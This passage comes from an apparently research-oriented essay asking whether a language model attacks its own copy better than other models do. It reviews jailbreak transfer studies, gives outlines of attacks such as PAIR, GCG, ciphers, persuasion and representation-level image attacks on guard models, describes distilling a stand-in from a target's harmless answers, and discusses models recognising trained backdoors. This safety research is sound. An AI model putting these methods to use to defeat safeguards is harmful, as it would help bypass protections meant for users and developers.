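The experiments also show why a comparison has to use the same method of attack throughout. Against Llama 3 8B, with 120 attempts per goal, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 15% of goals when it used PAIR, 49% when it made independent attempts and 66% when Red-TTT updated its weights. Each model's starting weights were the same in all three cases. A difference this large between methods could easily hide the effect of attacking a copy of the same model.

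To complete a two-model table, Qwen2.5-7B would also have to attack itself, and Llama 3 8B would have to attack both itself and Qwen. The version with independent attempts would be best because it leaves the attacker's weights unchanged. Red-TTT also has the target rate how convincing and specific its own replies are, and uses the ratings in the attacker's reward, so in a self-attack the same model would be attacker, target and part of the judge.

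### How large a table would be enough

The two-model formula extends to more models. If every model attacks itself and every other model, the same-model effect is the average result of the self-attacks minus the average result of the other attacks. Each added model makes the estimate more precise.

The table below gives approximate 95% margins of error for success rates near 50%. They are calculated with the standard formula for the variation of a percentage and assume that results in different pairs are independent.

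| Number of models | Pairs, including self-attacks | 50 goals per pair | 200 goals per pair | 1,000 goals per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | ±14 points | ±7 points | ±3 points |
| 5 | 25 | ±7 points | ±3.5 points | ±1.5 points |
| 25 | 625 | ±3 points | ±1.4 points | ±0.6 points |

An experiment with two models and 50 goals, a common size for a small jailbreak study, could miss an effect of 10 points. One with five models and 200 goals would take 5,000 attacks and could detect an effect of about four points. A laboratory could easily run that many attacks, and Panfilov and colleagues have already tested about as many model pairs as the largest design in the table would need.

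The real margins would be somewhat wider, because some attackers work better against some targets for reasons unrelated to shared weights. Adding models helps with this, but adding goals doesn't, because the same quirk affects every goal. Five models with 200 goals would therefore be a better use of 5,000 attacks than two models with 1,250 goals.

The choice of models matters as much as the number. If two models come from the same family, or one was trained on the other's output, an attack on the other model may have some of the same advantage or blind spots as a self-attack, and the formula will underestimate the effect. Ideally, the models would come from different developers, have similar capabilities, not refuse to attack, and jailbreak each other on between 20% and 80% of the goals.

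## Whether weaknesses are shared and whether a model knows its own

The claim that a model is its own best attacker assumes that its weaknesses are specific to its weights, so that an attacker with different weights is less likely to find them. It also assumes that the model has some knowledge of its weaknesses and can use that knowledge when writing an attack.

A copy has all of its target's weaknesses, because the same weights respond in the same way to the same text. This makes it a perfect stand-in for testing attacks. But the copy won't be good at writing attacks unless it also knows, or can work out, which wording will succeed. And if most weaknesses are common to all models, a copy has no special value even for testing, since any other model would do.

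### Sending the same prompts to a second model

In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research with its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 attacks transfer between models. They wrote prompts against four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B), then sent the prompts to Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each pairing they calculated a transfer ratio, the success rate on the second model divided by the success rate on the source. A ratio of 1 means the attack worked equally well on both.

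For three attacks, the average ratio was above 1. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source model is safer than the second one. A prompt written to get past the source model's stronger safeguards may fail on that model but still work on the second.

The table gives results for eight of the attacks. The source column gives each attack's average success rate across the four source models in the paper's main results, and the fifth column gives the ratio of the two averages.

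| Attack | Method in outline | Source models | Second models | Ratio of the two averages | Published average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Searches for text that makes a compliant opening likely | 74.3% | 43.4% | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| PAP | Rewrites the request with persuasion techniques | 48.1% | 35.8% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | Places the request inside another task | 78.5% | 32.3% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
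| PAIR | Refines the prompt with an attacker model | 39.0% | 28.4% | 0.73 | 1.34 |
| Flip | Reverses parts of the text | 43.9% | 22.9% | 0.52 | 1.32 |
| DrAttack | Splits the request into fragments | 26.1% | 11.4% | 0.44 | 2.62 |
| GPTFuzzer | Varies ready-made templates | 50.0% | 7.8% | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| CipherChat | Holds the conversation in a cipher | 29.3% | 3.7% | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The two ratio columns conflict for PAIR, Flip and DrAttack. Their published ratios suggest that they did better on the second models, but on average all three succeeded less often there. The difference comes from averaging ratios that have very small denominators. For example, DrAttack succeeded on only 2.5% of goals against Claude. If its Claude prompts succeeded 20% of the time on each of the three second models, those three pairings would each have a ratio of 8. The average over all 12 pairings would then be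 2, even if the attack failed completely in the other nine.

An average above 1 means that at least one pairing had a higher success rate on the second model than on the source. In those cases the prompt exploited a weakness that the source had to a lesser degree, so the weakness can't have been peculiar to the source's weights. But attacks more often lost between a quarter and nearly all of their success on the second model, so most also depended on something about the model they were tuned on.

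How much of its success an attack keeps on a second model depends on its method. Persuasion and PAIR's refined prompts kept about three-quarters of their success, while ciphers kept about an eighth. The second models are fairly small and may be unable to read the cipher, which could explain some of that loss.

These results can't show whether prompts transfer better within a family. Two of the second models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B, have relatives among the source models, but Xu and colleagues published only averages over all the pairings. They also didn't separately test prompts on a fresh copy of the model they were written for. The success rate would probably drop somewhat even there, because a model's replies vary between attempts.

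### Where a widely shared weakness stops

LLM-Adaptive transferred best of the 13. Xu and colleagues credit this to language models' tendency to continue consistently from whatever opening words they have produced. Once a model has begun to comply, it is likely to keep complying. This tendency comes from how all such models learn to continue text, so it should appear in models with quite different weights.

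LLM-Adaptive had the highest rate of transfer, yet its results were among the most uneven in the paper's main experiment, where the researchers ran each attack directly on ten models. It succeeded on 91–99% of goals against six models and on 0–5% against the other four, which were o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max. Part of the reason is that the three second models used to test transfer were all open models of modest size, while the four that resisted are available only through their developers' services.

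Whether a model appears to have a weakness can depend on which goals are used to test it. The attack succeeded on 0% of HarmBench goals against Qwen2.5-Max, compared with 96% against the small Qwen2.5-7B and 95% against Qwen3-235B. But Xu and colleagues also built a second set of goals with little overlap with HarmBench, and on those the attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-Max 74% of the time, so the model evidently did have the weakness. The attack may have failed on HarmBench because the developer had trained the model on those or similar requests, or because a filter in front of it recognised them.

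*Jailbreak Foundry* ran 30 published attack methods on each of ten models, with the same goals and judge. The results show how unevenly the attacks work and whether models are vulnerable to the same kinds. This wasn't a transfer test, because each method generated new prompts for each target.

Five of the ten models come from OpenAI, including GPT-5.1 and the open model gpt-oss-120b. One method that mixes a harmful request with another task jailbroke GPT-5.1 on 94% of goals and gpt-oss-120b on none. Methods that put the request into a formal structure, such as code or a specification, had an average success rate of 65.2% against GPT-5.1 and 2.1% against gpt-oss-120b. All 30 methods averaged 9.1% against gpt-oss-120b, but one that has the target decode the request in steps succeeded on 82% of goals.

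So models from the same developer don't necessarily share weaknesses. This fits OpenAI's finding that successful attacks from an early GPT-Red run did not always transfer among its nine defenders. But each of the 30 methods worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo on at least half of the goals. Finding a weakness in such a model tells an attacker little about whether other models share it, since almost every attack works on that model.

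### What similarity between models predicts

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a general rule for when jailbreaks transfer between models. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between half a billion and 70 billion weights. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, and each model answered all 10,329 resulting prompts ten times. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave.

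A jailbreak's *strength* on a model is the average of its ten scores, and its *success* is the highest. For example, a prompt that gets nine refusals and one fully harmful answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1.

To measure how alike two models are, they compared how the models represent ordinary requests. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, its internal representation of the text so far. Angell and colleagues recorded these numbers about four-fifths of the way through the layers for 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the most similar representations in one model and did the same in the other. The similarity of the two models is the overlap between these sets of neighbours:

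similarity = neighbours in both sets / neighbours in either set

If two models' sets of 100 neighbours have 50 prompts in common, the sets contain 150 different prompts between them, and the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Two exact copies would score 1. The measure uses only which prompts a model treats as alike, not the numbers themselves, so it can compare models of different sizes. All the prompts are harmless, so refusal training doesn't dominate the result.

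Finally, the researchers measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on another. They used AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first model than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the second. A value of 0.5 would mean that strength on the first model doesn't predict success on the second, and 1 would mean that it predicts success perfectly.

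Jailbreak transfer was easier to predict between similar models. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer. High similarity therefore seems sufficient, but not necessary, for two models to share weaknesses. One would expect this if some jailbreaks exploit behaviors common to nearly all models while others depend on how a particular model represents text.

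Models with at least 14 billion weights followed the trend much more closely, but there were only six of them, and three were versions of Llama with 70 billion weights. Those three have similar training data and design as well as similar representations, so any of these similarities could explain why they share weaknesses.

AUROC also suits the question of shared weaknesses better than a plain success rate, because it compares the pattern of failures and depends little on how many there are. Jailbreaks can have the same order of effectiveness against a robust model and a fragile one, even though fewer succeed against the robust model.

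These findings apply less directly to exact copies. Angell and colleagues rarely found a similarity above 0.5, which corresponds to agreement on about 67 of 100 neighbours, and copies are far above that range. Copies should share weaknesses more than any pair in the study, but the data can't show how much better a stand-in a copy is than a close relative.

Even a copy would be an imperfect guide to the result of any single attempt on the target. For nearly one prompt in five, the same model's ten answers ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest. An attack that fails on a copy may therefore succeed on the target by chance.

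### Making one model more like another

A correlation between similarity and transfer might have another cause, such as shared training data. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more alike on purpose through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers. The teacher answered 52,000 harmless instructions, and the student trained on those answers together with 5,120 of its own refusals, which helped preserve its safeguards. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

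They did this for three pairs of models from different families. In one pair, Qwen2.5-14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, and their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from roughly 44 shared neighbours per 100 to 59. Similarity rose by 0.10–0.12 in the other two pairs.

After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. In the test with a fixed collection of prompts, the prompts and the teacher stayed the same, and only which prompts counted as strong on the student changed. A prompt's strength on the student therefore better predicted whether it would work on the teacher. Prompts that GCG optimised specifically against the student also transferred better after distillation.

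This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves, but it covers only three pairs, each trained once with one configuration. Another control would be to train the student on a third model's harmless answers. If prompts still transferred better to the original teacher, resemblance to that teacher would not be the cause.

The result supports the idea that a copy is useful for practicing attacks, since even a partial resemblance helps. But it also means that an outsider can get some of that benefit without the target's weights, by training a stand-in on the target's harmless answers. The developer would see nothing suspicious in the requests. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers need safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers, because refusal training can't prevent this.

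The experiment also covers only the model on which an attacker tests prompts, not the model that writes them. Ramesh and colleagues' "self-jailbreak effect" combined the two, and the findings on transfer suggest that testing on a copy could by itself produce a good part of the effect.

### Attacks built on a model's internals

Sharing weights matters most when an attack directly changes a model's internal representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared two kinds of attack on image classifiers. One made small changes to the picture, and the other changed only the representation at a chosen layer. Changes to the picture could also fool other classifiers, while changes to representations showed little or no transfer.

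A network with two linear layers shows why. It turns an input x into W₁x and then into W₂W₁x. Now insert any reversible transformation Q after the first layer and undo it in the second:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The two networks give the same output for every input, though their weights differ. A change e to the input changes both outputs by W₂W₁e. But a change d to the middle layer changes the first network's output by W₂d and the second's by W₂Q⁻¹d, which may be very different. Knowing how to manipulate the first network's internals is then of little use against the second.

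An exact copy has the same internal arrangement, so any such attack would work just as well on it. This is the clearest case in which identical weights give an attacking model an advantage that a similar model wouldn't have.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, found almost as sharp a contrast using attacks on the input. They attacked four guard models, which are input filters that check images as well as text. The attack makes a guard reject a safe image, so it produces false alarms rather than the harmful answers a jailbreak produces, but it tests the same question about transfer.

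The attacker needs the guard's weights. It collects images that the guard labels unsafe and records how the guard's vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, represents them. It then adjusts a harmless photograph in small steps until the encoder represents it similarly to the unsafe images and the guard labels it unsafe. No colour value changes by more than about 6% of its range.

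On realistic user requests that the attacker hadn't seen, these images caused false alarms in 75.6–85.9% of cases on the guard they were made for and in 0.7–3.7% on the other three guards. The attack kept at most about 5% of its success when moved to another guard, while persuasive rewriting kept around 74% in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to differences between the guards' vision encoders. Two of the guards, LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, come from the same project and have the same task, but images made for one almost never worked on the other. Low transfer is an advantage for an attacker who runs a rival service, because the images won't disrupt the attacker's own guard.

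These images fail to transfer even though they alter the input, as the successful attacks on image classifiers did. Transfer therefore depends less on where the attacker makes the change than on what the search aims at. A search aimed at one encoder's representations finds tiny patterns that affect only that encoder, while a search limited to readable language has to use meanings that many models share.

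The division isn't perfect. LLM-Adaptive's search uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its next tokens, and Xu and colleagues classify it as needing full access in one place and only a stand-in model in another. Either way, it uses more than the target's replies. It targeted a habit that other models share, and it transferred better than any attack that used replies alone.

Most self-attacks in this field use ordinary language, and the attacker can't read its own weights or calculate with them. It therefore can't use the large advantage that identical weights give to attacks on a model's internals, unless it can somehow consult its weights by thinking about itself.

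### Testing for self-knowledge

Researchers call that ability introspection. A model's correct statement about itself doesn't prove introspection, because the model could have learned that fact from its training data. For example, many models can report that they refuse requests for malicious software, but so can anyone who has read about them.

A stricter test compares how well two models predict the behaviour of one of them. Researchers record model A's behaviour on many questions, then use the same records to train both A and another model, B, to predict that behaviour from the questions. Both then predict A's behaviour on new questions. If A does better, it must have used something that the records don't contain. The researchers also need to allow for differences in the models' general ability, for example by having each predict the other, much as the calculation of the same-model effect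 does for attacks.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this test with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models. They asked the models to predict simple properties of an answer, such as whether it would favour a short-term or long-term option. Models predicted their own answers better than other models predicted them, even when the other model was generally stronger.

The researchers then trained a model further to change its behaviour. Its predictions about itself moved in the same direction, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised the earlier records. The model may partly work out the answer it would give, without writing it out, and then describe that answer.

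A model's ability to predict its own responses would be just what an attacker needs, but Binder and colleagues found it only on simple tasks, after special training. They couldn't produce it on more complex tasks or on questions unlike those in the training. Predicting how a model will respond to a long, deceptive request is much harder than predicting one property of a short answer.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They studied 21 open models' knowledge of grammar and word prediction. In both areas, researchers can observe what a model "knows" directly from the probabilities it assigns to text. For example, a model that assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a faulty version of it has some knowledge of the rule, regardless of how it answers questions about that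 rule.

Researchers compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of other models. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but they didn't. Although the models often answered correctly, their answers gave no sign of privileged access to their own internals.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues only asked theirs questions. Their comparisons also differ, which matters for self-attack. Binder and colleagues' predictors included models from different developers, so any close relative of a model might share some of its advantage in predicting itself. Song and colleagues accounted for how similar the models were and found no remaining advantage.

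In a later paper, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They tested whether models could judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Models could seem to know their temperature without introspecting in this sense, because the text gives clues that any reader could use.

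The same standard works well for red-teaming. If a copy needs 50 attempts to find a weakness and an equally capable outsider also needs 50, the copy has shown no self-knowledge.

### Having a weakness, reporting it and exploiting it

A model can have a weakness that it can't describe. Adversarial images are an extreme case, because the pattern that triggers a false alarm has no meaning in ordinary language. The same is true of GCG's unreadable strings, which a program finds by calculating with the model's weights rather than by asking the model about its weaknesses.

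A model may be able to report a weakness without being able to identify what would exploit it. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to behave in particular ways without reading a description of that behaviour. A model trained to write insecure code could afterwards state that its code was insecure. Some of the models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appeared only when the input contained a particular trigger. They could sometimes recognise that they had a backdoor, even when the trigger was absent, but by default they couldn't produce the trigger when asked for it.

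An attacker with that kind of self-knowledge would know that an attack exists but be unable to write it. Jailbreaks may be even harder for a model to report than backdoors. The researchers had trained the backdoors into the models, so the models had learned the connection between trigger and behaviour. Many jailbreaks work because training left something out, and a model may have learned nothing about that gap that it could report.

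An attacking model that gets feedback doesn't need self-knowledge to exploit weaknesses in its copy. J2's attackers usually failed until they had feedback, and an unrelated model could have used that feedback too. A model might even exploit a weakness in its copy but, if asked, deny having the same weakness.

A direct test of self-knowledge for red-teaming would therefore ask a model, before any attack, which of a large set of jailbreaks would work on it. An equally capable model, trained on the same records of earlier successes and failures, would also predict which would work on the first model. Angell and colleagues already have suitable data, with ten judged answers from each of 20 models to more than 10,000 prompts, and researchers could score the predictions with their AUROC measure. One of the predictors should be closely related to the target, to distinguish self-knowledge from similarity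 between related models.

A second stage would let both models write attacks and see the replies. Suppose both break the target on 80% of goals after 20 attempts, but the copy reaches 50% after two attempts and the other model only after eight. The copy's advantage would show in the early success rates but not in the final ones. If the two models' success rates were the same from the first attempt onward, any knowledge the copy had of itself would not have helped it as an attacker.
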